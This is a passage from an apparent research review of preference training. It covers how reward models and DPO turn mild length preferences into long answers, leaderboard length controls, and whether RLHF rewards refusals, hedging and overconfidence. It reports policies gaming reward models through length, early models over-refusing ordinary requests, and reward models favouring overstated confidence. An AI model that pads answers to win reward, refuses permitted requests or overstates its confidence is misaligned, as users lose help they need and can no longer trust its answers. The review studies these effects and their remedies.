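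Hu and colleagues compared length-controlled scores with people's choices. They also tried an alternative, AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a GPT-4 answer of similar length. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to every instruction, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words, so a 450-word answer is compared with the reference of 400 to 600 words. The table shows how often people and GPT-4 preferred three kinds of GPT-4 answer to the reference.

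| GPT-4's answers | People | GPT-4 as judge | Length-controlled | People, matched length | GPT-4 as judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

For concise answers, the length-controlled score is 24 points above the rate at which people chose them. The two figures should differ, because people's choices between answers of unequal length include the length preference that the control is meant to remove. Hu and colleagues nevertheless see the gap as a flaw in the method. People's choices at matched length are a fairer standard, and compared with those, the length-controlled score is 6 points too high for concise answers and 2 points too low for detailed ones.

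The largest error, almost 10 points, is for answers GPT-4 wrote when asked to be detailed, relevant and logical. People preferred these answers to references of similar length 59% of the time, but their length-controlled score is just under 50%. Length control would produce this kind of error if it removed some credit for depth. However, this is only one comparison, and the matched references are different texts from those the regression used.

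A defender of length control can argue that it still rewards depth within a given length. If one model fits more useful analysis into 300 words than another, the model term should reflect that. But the score no longer credits a model for writing 900 words when a question needs them. This may not matter much to users who can ask for more detail, but it matters more to those who rely on the model to decide how much to write.

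Matching lengths has the advantage that the judge compares real answers, whereas the regression predicts the result at equal length. The prediction is least certain for a model whose answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, because the data contain few comparisons at equal length.

Hu and colleagues matched answers by length to test whether DPO improves answers or only lengthens them. In three sizes of the open model Tülu 2, DPO added about 80 words to the average answer and raised the win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. When the reference answers were matched for length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. By this rough measure, length explains between a sixth and a third of the improvement. The matching is loose, since a 390-word answer may still be compared with a 210-word one.

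Matching lengths also doesn't show whether a long answer was necessary. If a question needs only one word, a reference of 400 to 600 words will contain a lot of padding, and a padded answer may do well against it.

### Excess length where a short answer is enough

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* introduced a test for such cases, YapBench, in January 2026. It has 304 prompts, each with a minimal answer that is still correct and clear. Some prompts can be answered with a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*, and others with one line of code. The rest, such as a row of smileys, are too vague or meaningless to answer, so the model should only acknowledge them briefly or ask for clarification. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond the minimal answer. The overall score is the average of the medians for the three kinds of prompt.

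Of the 76 models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least wordy, with an overall score of 22.7 characters. GPT-4 scored 51.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 86.8. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered in one word, while several newer models added Jupiter's diameter and other facts.

The results do not show a clear trend toward longer answers. Newer models tended to score higher for excess length, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models, which could easily be chance. Many models were brief on one kind of prompt and wordy on another. GPT-5.2 wrote a median of 21 excess characters when asked for a line of code, but 190 in reply to vague or meaningless prompts. For Grok 4 Fast, the medians were 1.5 for code and 153.5 for factual questions.

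YapBench counts only the visible answer, so long hidden reasoning does not affect the score. It also doesn't check whether answers are correct, on the grounds that the factual and coding prompts are easy for almost any chatbot. It did not compare models before and after preference training, so it can't show that such training caused the excess length. Some users may also welcome added context, such as a sentence about Jupiter.

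### Current leaderboards

Leaderboards now often show more than one ranking. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes style control on another leaderboard based on human preferences. The right correction may depend on the task. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena switched its search ranking to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores by default in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on chat.

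In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Arena argues that rewarding style is not wrong in itself, since chatbots need to communicate well, and is more worried about style that hides errors. AI agents search the web to check the claims in each answer, and the answer whose claims have the higher average probability of being true wins on factuality. By default this result has a weight of 25% and human votes have 75%. Because the measure is an average, ten true claims score no higher than two. It can penalise a longer answer if the added text contains errors, but it gives no extra credit for depth.

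Arena has also begun to automate voting with *AutoEval scores*, which come from a reward model trained on millions of human votes and are used to rank new models until enough people have voted on them. Arena reports that the reward model predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than leading AI judges do. Those judges also have biases unrelated to length. Arena found in September 2026 that they prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Training on people's votes avoids some of these problems, but the reward model will presumably learn the voters' preference for length as well.

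## How reward models and training turn a mild preference for length into long answers

When people slightly prefer longer answers, a reward model fitted to their choices can give scores that closely track length, and a policy trained on those scores can write answers far longer than the ones people chose. Researchers noticed early that RLHF lengthens answers, but most dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues investigated the effect in detail.

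The experiments used three datasets to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the preferences come from users' votes on technical answers on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair by following instructions, such as an added instruction to be unhelpful when writing the rejected answer.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
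|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average answer before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward unrelated to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To get the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token buckets, and measured how much the reward rose within each bucket. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within buckets. Almost all of the increase came from the policy writing longer answers.

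The 2% figure is probably a little too low. PPO lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few length buckets contained answers from both before and after training, which leaves little to compare. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the share unrelated to length was 15%. The figure for Stack is high because its answers were already close to the length limit before PPO and had little room to gain reward by getting longer.

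One WebGPT question is why adults don't roll off the bed. Before PPO, the model answered in one 29-word sentence that attributed this to muscle memory. Afterwards, it wrote seven sentences and about 175 words. The longer answer added that falling out of bed can hurt and that some medical conditions cause movement at night, then concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort, which contradicts its opening sentence. On another question, about which mixture a strong magnet would separate, the model incorrectly chose paper cups and plastic cups before PPO and correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails afterwards. The later answer also spent a sentence or more on each wrong option.

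### A reward that measures only length

If the learned reward mostly measures length, a reward that measures nothing else should work about as well. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer is exactly the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's models, then compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's. The table shows how often the trained policy won, with its average answer length in brackets.

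| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, without training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward nearly matched the reward model on WebGPT and slightly beat it on the other two datasets. A reward model that had learned much about quality should have done better than a formula that ignores content.

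The annotators responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone wrote only 18 tokens more than the starting model and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text but won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect this is because the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that these reward models added little beyond length, but weaker evidence that the longer answers were no better.

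### How reward models come to rely on length

The reward models' scores followed length much more closely than the preferences did. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. WebGPT had the smallest length imbalance in its data, but its reward model had the strongest correlation. That model was also the least accurate at predicting the preferred answer in new pairs, at 61.5%, compared with 70% for Stack and 80% for RLCD.

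To look for an explanation, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model learned little from them. In the pairs it was confident about, the preferred answer was usually the longer one. When it was confidently wrong, it had in most cases scored the longer answer higher. This suggests that the reward model relies on length where quality is hard to learn. For example, it learns very little from a pair in which the worse answer contains a subtle factual error, but it easily learns to favor longer answers from pairs in which the longer one wins.

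One remedy is to balance the data. The researchers dropped pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference. The correlation fell to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, but only to 0.62 on RLCD. Accuracy also fell, to 61.9% on Stack and to 52.6% on WebGPT, barely better than guessing.

The effect on the policy was just as uneven. On Stack, training with the balanced reward model shortened the average answer from 203 tokens to 148, and those answers beat the ones from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD, the answers still grew, to 82 tokens, and won only 44% of comparisons. Balancing seems to help when the data contain a feature other than length that the reward model can learn.

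Whether training lengthens answers also depends on what raters judge. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of which answer was less harmful, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO did not lengthen the answers. This may be because refusals are short and usually harmless.

A later experiment shows that respectable overall accuracy can hide a reliance on length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, a widely used collection of human preferences. People had preferred the longer answer in just 58% of the pairs. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, predicted 71% of the choices in the test data, but it was right 80% of the time when people had preferred the longer answer and only 59% of the time when they had preferred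 the shorter one.

### How little biased data it takes

Formatting offers a cleaner test of how easily a reward model picks up a surface cue, because bold text or list markers can be removed without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with about 71,600 preference pairs, after removing every example with bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the formatted version of an answer always beat the plain one. For each type of formatting, they tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in that formatting.

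| Pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

(Each column comes from separate reward models, trained with extra pairs for that type of formatting only.)

About 100 extra pairs were enough to raise the preference for lists from roughly even to 71.5%, and about 500 raised the preference for bold text to 88%. These pairs were unusually effective because only the formatting differed and the formatted version always won. A real preference for length is noisier, and the longer answer usually also differs in content. Still, the result fits the pattern in the WebGPT data, where the reward model seemed to learn mostly from a minority of easy pairs.

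Deleting the formatted examples didn't remove the problem completely. Even the reward model trained without any bold text preferred the bold version slightly more often than not. When Zhang and colleagues used that reward model to label pairs for DPO, the resulting policy used more bold text and more lists than the starting model.

### Why a weak KL penalty multiplies the effect

Answers can grow much longer even if the reward model's scores don't correlate strongly with length. The formula for the best possible policy, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β), shows how much length a mild preference can add.

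Suppose that raters prefer an answer with 100 extra tokens in 60% of comparisons when everything else is equal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a lead of log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405 in reward, or 0.00405 per token. Suppose also that the lengths of the starting model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 60. If L is the length of an answer, the best policy writes answers of that length with a probability proportional to

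exp(−(L − 200)² / (2 × 60²)) × exp(0.00405 × L / β)

The first factor is the original bell curve and the second is the effect of the reward. Completing the square shows that their product is another bell curve with the same standard deviation, whose mean has moved by

shift = slope × variance / β = 0.00405 × 3,600 / β = 14.6 / β

With β at 0.1, the average answer grows from 200 tokens to 346. Halving β to 0.05 doubles the increase, bringing the average to 492. Even the smaller increase makes the average answer longer than more than 99% of the starting model's answers, although raters would prefer a 346-token answer to a 200-token one in only 64% of comparisons.

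A 60% preference for an answer with 100 extra tokens means odds of 1.5 to 1 in its favour. Dividing the reward by β inside the exponential raises these odds to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, that is 1.5 to the tenth power, so training multiplies the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's by about 58. With β at 0.05, the factor is more than 3,000.

This calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the 60% preference exactly and gives every extra token the same reward, however long the answer already is. It also assumes that length is unrelated to everything else that affects the reward, that there is no length limit, and that training runs until it reaches the best possible policy.

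Dropping the assumption that length is unrelated to quality gives a more general formula. If reward and length both follow bell curves and vary together, the mean length moves by

shift = correlation × standard deviation of reward × standard deviation of length / β

All three quantities are calculated across different answers to the same prompt. If better answers tend to be longer, quality accounts for part of the correlation and part of the growth in length. The formula also implies that, with the same reward model and β, a model whose answers vary widely in length will change more than one whose answers are all about equally long.

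Real training follows the formula only loosely. When Singhal and colleagues raised β from 0.04 to 0.12, growth in length should have fallen to a third. On WebGPT it fell further, from 130 tokens to 20. On RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. On Stack it fell from 54 to 47, but the length limit had already held growth back there. Their runs lasted only 150 to 200 steps, so the policies had probably not reached the optimum.

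The assumption of a constant reward per token is also doubtful for long answers. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict their reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then more slowly up to 200. Beyond 200 tokens, they could not distinguish the relation from noise.

A curve like this curbs growth in answer length. Suppose that in the worked example the reward rises by 0.00405 per token up to 250 tokens and then stays flat.

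| Strength of the KL penalty | Growth if the reward keeps rising | Growth if the reward is flat above 250 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 146 tokens | about 60 tokens |
| β = 0.05 | 292 tokens | about 72 tokens |

When the reward stops rising beyond a certain length, halving β makes little difference because most answers are already past that length. Training against this kind of reward model would lengthen short answers but would not keep pushing them toward the length limit.

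The curve probably flattens at different lengths for different reward models. The answers in Anthropic's dialogue data average fewer than 80 tokens, so a reward model trained on them gets few examples longer than 200 tokens. Hu and colleagues found that when GPT-4 was the judge, its preference for length kept growing until answers reached about 700 words.

### Length growth in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, so it might seem to avoid the problem. In theory, however, it has the same best policy as RLHF, and if it fits the same preferences perfectly it will lengthen answers just as much. The policy itself plays the part of the reward model. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to an answer is

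β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) = β × sum over tokens of log(π(token) / π₀(token))

Because this is a sum, small changes at each token add up over a long answer. In the worked example with β at 0.1, the sum has to grow by 0.00405 / 0.1, or about 0.04, for each extra token. The policy can do this by making each extra token about 4% more likely than it was under the starting model. Over 100 tokens, these increases multiply to the same factor of 58. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents a proof that DPO's optimisation process is sensitive to length. Its modified version of DPO reduced answer length by 10–40% and improved performance, which suggests that the ordinary version put too much weight on length.

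Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the effect in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. DPO turned these gaps of three or four tokens into answers that were on average about twice as long as those in the data. They trained with three values of β, and lower values gave longer answers, as the worked example would predict.

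The answers also grew early in training, almost doubling in length within the first tenth of an epoch on the dialogue data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same time, and further training only made the answers longer and moved the policy further from its starting point. Park and colleagues suggest that models trained with DPO quickly learn to write more, which raises the win rate when the judge favors length, and then fail to learn subtler features of good answers.

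Park and colleagues also looked for the cause in DPO's implicit reward. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on answers the policy had written itself. They conclude that the problem arises when the policy moves beyond its training data, much as it does when PPO exploits an ordinary reward model.

Part of that correlation may be an artefact of how the implicit reward is calculated. For text sampled from the policy, the expected value of log(π(token) / π₀(token)) is never negative, because it is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. The sum over an answer's tokens therefore tends to rise with length, even if the policy learned nothing about length in training. Consistent with this, the correlation also appeared in versions trained with a length penalty, whose answers were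 only mildly longer than the starting model's.

A simpler explanation is that DPO gives the policy no feedback on its own outputs, so nothing corrects it when it starts writing at lengths that are rare in the data. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training, which makes it more prone to overfitting than PPO.

This doesn't mean that DPO lengthens answers more than PPO does. On the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, it lengthened them less.

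| Average answer, in tokens | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| After DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| After PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The same difference appears in formatting. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with one reward model that was biased toward bold text and lists. Ordinary DPO learned from a single batch of labelled answers, while PPO and a repeated form of DPO kept generating and scoring new ones. PPO and repeated DPO ended up using more bold text and lists than ordinary DPO, and repeated DPO reached ordinary DPO's final level of bias with only a third as many pairs. Scoring new answers gives the policy more feedback, but if the reward model is biased, it also gives the policy more chances to learn that bias.

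### Two ways to change the DPO objective

Park and colleagues derived a version of DPO with a length penalty, now usually called R-DPO. They subtract α from the reward for every token, which changes the best policy to

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp((r(x, y) − α × length) / β) / Z(x)

In the worked example, setting α to 0.00405 would cancel the reward for length, and the average answer would stay at 200 tokens. The training objective applies the penalty by adding α × (length of the preferred answer − length of the rejected one) inside the logistic function. When the preferred answer is longer, this term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from the pair than it would without the penalty. It learns more when the preferred answer is shorter.

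In one of the main comparisons on dialogue data, α was 0.01. At that setting, an answer with 100 extra tokens has to be good enough to win 73% of comparisons before it earns a higher reward than the shorter one. The penalty kept answers much closer to the starting model's length without significantly changing GPT-4's verdicts at the same β. Combining the penalty with a low β helped more. The resulting policies wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO with a β of 0.5, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. With the penalty, a policy can move further from the starting model without longer answers being the main change. The evidence comes from one small model and 256 answers per setting.

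SimPO, another variant, takes an average over tokens instead of a sum. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the starting model from the formula and define the reward as

β × log π(answer) / number of tokens

and require the preferred answer to lead by a fixed margin. The division matters because the log-probability of an answer is a sum of negative numbers, so it falls as the answer gets longer. For instance, 100 tokens with an average of −1 add up to −100, while 150 such tokens add up to −150. If raters preferred the longer answer and training used the sum, the policy would have to raise the average for the longer answer above −0.67 just to draw level. Training would thus inflate the probability of long texts in general. With the average, both answers start at −1.

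Removing the division made the policy produce long, repetitive text and lowered its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 21.5% to 11.9%, below the 15.1% of ordinary DPO. The trained policy still tended to give the longer answer in a pair a higher reward, even when the shorter one was preferred.

Meng and colleagues also measured the correlation between an answer's average log-probability and its length. It was 0.82 without dividing by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The correlation is lower for DPO than for the undivided version because DPO compares the policy with the starting model, whose log-probability also falls as answers get longer, so much of the effect cancels.

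These correlations are a poor guide to how long the answers are. Meng and colleagues point out that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's, or slightly shorter. Neither method lengthened the answers of a Llama 3 model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. Those answers averaged 1,899 characters before training, 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO. Google's Gemma 2 gave shorter answers to begin with, and SimPO raised their average from 1,571 characters to 1,833. Answers may have less room to lengthen in models that developers have already tuned on preferences, which would fit a reward that levels off at greater lengths.

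### Whether newer reward models still favour length

The strongest evidence for length bias in reward models comes from 2023 and 2024, and some developers have since curated their training data to avoid it. But uncurated preference data still favors longer answers. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, a gap of 20%. That is much wider, in relative terms, than the gap in the training data that led DPO to double answer length.

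Fein and colleagues tested four recent reward models and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The clearest sign of a change comes from their mathematics test, which includes concise and verbose versions of correct solutions. The first two columns show how often each reward model scored a correct solution higher than an incorrect one. The other columns show, in order, the correlation between reward and length across a benchmark of varied prompts, among 64 answers to the same everyday prompt, and among 64 answers to the same mathematics problem.

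| Reward model | Concise correct | Verbose correct | Varied prompts | Same everyday prompt | Same maths problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

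DeBERTa could not distinguish a correct solution from an incorrect one of similar length, but it scored the correct one higher 84% of the time when that solution was nearly three times as long. All four newer models favored the correct solution less often when it was longer. AllenAI's model, for example, scored the correct solution higher 81% of the time when it was concise but only 56% of the time when it was verbose. Fein and colleagues think that attempts to remove a preference for long answers overcorrected and created a preference for short ones.

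Length may not explain the whole drop. The verbose solutions came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which was prompted to rewrite the concise ones at two or three times the length, with more explanation and context but the same final answer. A model of that size can introduce errors or clumsy repetition when it expands a solution, and a good reward model should score those solutions lower. Many people would also dislike such a long solution to a school mathematics problem.

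Outside this test, all of the newer models still gave longer answers higher scores on average across varied prompts. But these correlations between length and score combine answers to different questions. Among answers to the same everyday prompt, the correlations were much weaker, and the one for AllenAI's model was slightly negative.

These are far below the correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 among answers to the same prompt. But the comparison probably overstates the progress. Even the old DeBERTa model, with its obvious bias in mathematics, had a correlation of only 0.168 on everyday prompts, so some of the difference must come from the prompts and the model that wrote the answers.

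Even a weak correlation between reward and length can make answers longer. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, lengths have a standard deviation of 60 tokens and β is 0.1, then under the general formula Skywork-Llama's correlation of 0.134 would lengthen answers by 80 tokens, and AllenAI's −0.061 would shorten them by 37. Fein and colleagues did not train policies with these reward models, so it is unclear whether either change would occur in practice.

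They did test a way to remove the bias. They recorded the reward model's internal activations for verbose and concise correct solutions and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction, p, that represents verbosity. The correction removes the part of each new answer's activations, h, that lies along it:

corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

AllenAI's accuracy on verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and the larger Skywork-Qwen model's rose from 71.0% to 81.4%. Skywork-Llama's gain of about two points was not significant. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which confirms that its earlier accuracy had come from length. On a general benchmark, average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

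The correction was less clearly useful for choosing good answers. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because DeBERTa improved. For everyday prompts, the correction used a new direction derived from long and short answers to such prompts. Four of the corrected models then chose slightly better answers by length-controlled win rate, but AllenAI's chose worse ones. Before the correction, AllenAI's was the only model that had slightly favoured shorter answers to these prompts.

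Fein and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that adjusts rewards for length across all prompts at once. On everyday prompts, the earlier method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116, because the adjustment made several reward models favour short answers. A policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so a reward model with little length bias across prompts can still train it to write more, or less, than a question needs.

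## Whether preference training rewards cautious answers

The claim that RLHF favours low-risk answers covers at least four behaviours, which may have different causes. A model can refuse a request. It can hedge, by piling up qualifications or listing possibilities without choosing one. It can express uncertainty, by stating its confidence or admitting that it doesn't know. Or it can give the conventional answer, the one most texts on the subject would give. "It depends on many factors" is a hedge that doesn't indicate the model's confidence, whereas "probably 7 × 13, but I'm only 60% sure" expresses uncertainty and still commits to an answer.

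### Refusals

The best-documented case of training that made a model evasive is Anthropic's, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers made two sets of comparisons. For one, they asked the model for help and chose the more helpful answer. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, which training then treated as the worse of the pair.

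In the harmlessness comparisons, nobody had to consider whether a reply was useful. "I can't answer that" is rarely the more harmful of two replies, so a model can score well by recognising risky requests and declining them. Bai and colleagues expected models to learn this more easily than helpfulness. Some of their early models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly corrected it by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

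A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), adds that the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. So the evasiveness did come from human judgments, but Anthropic had asked these workers to judge harm.

This data also changed which text a reward model scored highly. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. One was trained on comparisons of web-based answers, summaries and synthetic instructions, and the other on the same data plus Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the dialogues for 19 features, including harmlessness and refusal, and a regression estimated how much each feature added to the reward. Harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text in the first version and 2.09 points higher in the second, on scales that spanned about 14 points.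 The second version also rewarded refusals more. Since both versions had the same architecture, the added dialogues are the likely cause.

People who are not rating answers for harm usually dislike refusals. Refusal phrases lowered ratings in PRISM, and the effect was much larger in Chatbot Arena votes. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 Arena comparisons, each with a single prompt and two answers. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier that separates ethical refusals from technical ones, such as a reply that the model cannot access live prices.

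| Type of answer | Share of comparisons won | Share won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

(Many comparisons ended in ties, including 31% of those involving a normal answer.)

Ethical refusals won only 0.16 times as often as they lost. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward about 1.8 points below a typical rival's, so training on these votes alone would strongly discourage refusing. Voters were more lenient when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request.

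Arena's visitors come to test chatbots, and they may react differently from people using them for a task. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used logs of real conversations to estimate how a refusal affected the chance that the user would send another message. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, which Kireyev treated as a natural experiment. In 7 of the 13 samples large enough for a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other 6 showed no clear effect.

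Simple averages would have exaggerated how much refusals discourage users from continuing. Users of Koala, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points after adjustment for the prompt. People who send risky prompts are more likely to leave whatever the reply. Continuing is also a poor measure of approval. In one sample of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

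Pasch's *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025) reports that AI judges rate ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users do, with no such difference for technical refusals. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges could therefore end up with a model that refuses more often than its users would like.

### From refusals to safe completions

A model can also give part of what the user asked for. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) had 480 participants evaluate different ways of handling potentially harmful requests. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The nine chatbots in the study rarely did this, and the six reward models undervalued such replies.

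OpenAI adopted a similar approach for GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's earlier safety training taught models to comply in full if they judged a request acceptable and to refuse otherwise. This works badly for questions whose answers have both innocent and dangerous uses, such as how much current it takes to ignite a firework. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that judges the safety of the answer instead of the intent behind the question. The reward multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. The table illustrates this with invented scores for three replies to a question about fireworks.

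| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General principles and safety advice | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Full technical instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If only harm counted, as in Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the refusal and the general advice would tie. Multiplying the scores favours the more useful of the two, while unsafe instructions receive no reward, however helpful they are. OpenAI found that models trained this way were safer on dual-use questions and substantially more helpful overall, and that their remaining safety failures were less severe. A developer can therefore make a model less evasive by changing how raters' judgments are combined, even if the judgments themselves stay the same.

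### Hedging

The main evidence on hedging comes from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that the model sometimes hedged on simple questions. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the outcome was hard to predict and depended on several factors. They suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. Labelers may then have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model would have learned the same preference.

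Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation by training a second model on labels collected without the instruction. It is plausible, though, because OpenAI's instructions to the labelers of book summaries seem to have reduced their preference for length. And the PRISM participants, who had no instruction to reward humility, gave cautious phrases almost no weight.

Raters may still reward some hedging indirectly. They will probably mark an answer down if they notice a factual error, and a hedged answer makes fewer definite claims that could be wrong. This should matter most when the question is hard and the rater can check specific claims.

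### Expressing uncertainty

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters in preference datasets used to train language models were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Chatbots in the study seldom expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the researchers prompted them to state their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were incorrect. Earlier, InstructGPT's labelers had rewarded humility. The two findings are compatible if people prefer confident answers by default and a developer's instructions can override that preference.

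The dataset evidence has a weakness, since answers that express doubt may also be worse. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by testing reward models on answers with confidence scores attached. The reward models tended to favour high stated confidence regardless of the answer's quality. A policy trained against such a model can gain reward by claiming more confidence without becoming more accurate.

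Leng and colleagues also tried two remedies. One trains the reward model on examples with explicit confidence scores, to favour high confidence for good answers and low confidence for bad ones. The other adjusts the reward during PPO according to whether an answer scores above or below the recent average. Both reduced the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy, and performance stayed close to that of ordinary PPO. Using PPO with preferences therefore does not have to produce overconfidence.

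People like it even less when a system admits ignorance than when it expresses doubt. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with answers prepared in advance. Some answers were correct and others were plausible but false. In four of the five groups, the system declined to answer two or four of the questions. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

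Satisfaction with bare refusals averaged about 1.2. Adding a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised the average to 1.9 when there were two refusals. With four refusals, the average was 1.4, and the gain was not statistically significant. False answers scored much higher. In the group that saw no refusals, satisfaction averaged 3.38, and the typical gap between correct and false answers was about 0.75, so false answers must have averaged roughly 3.0.

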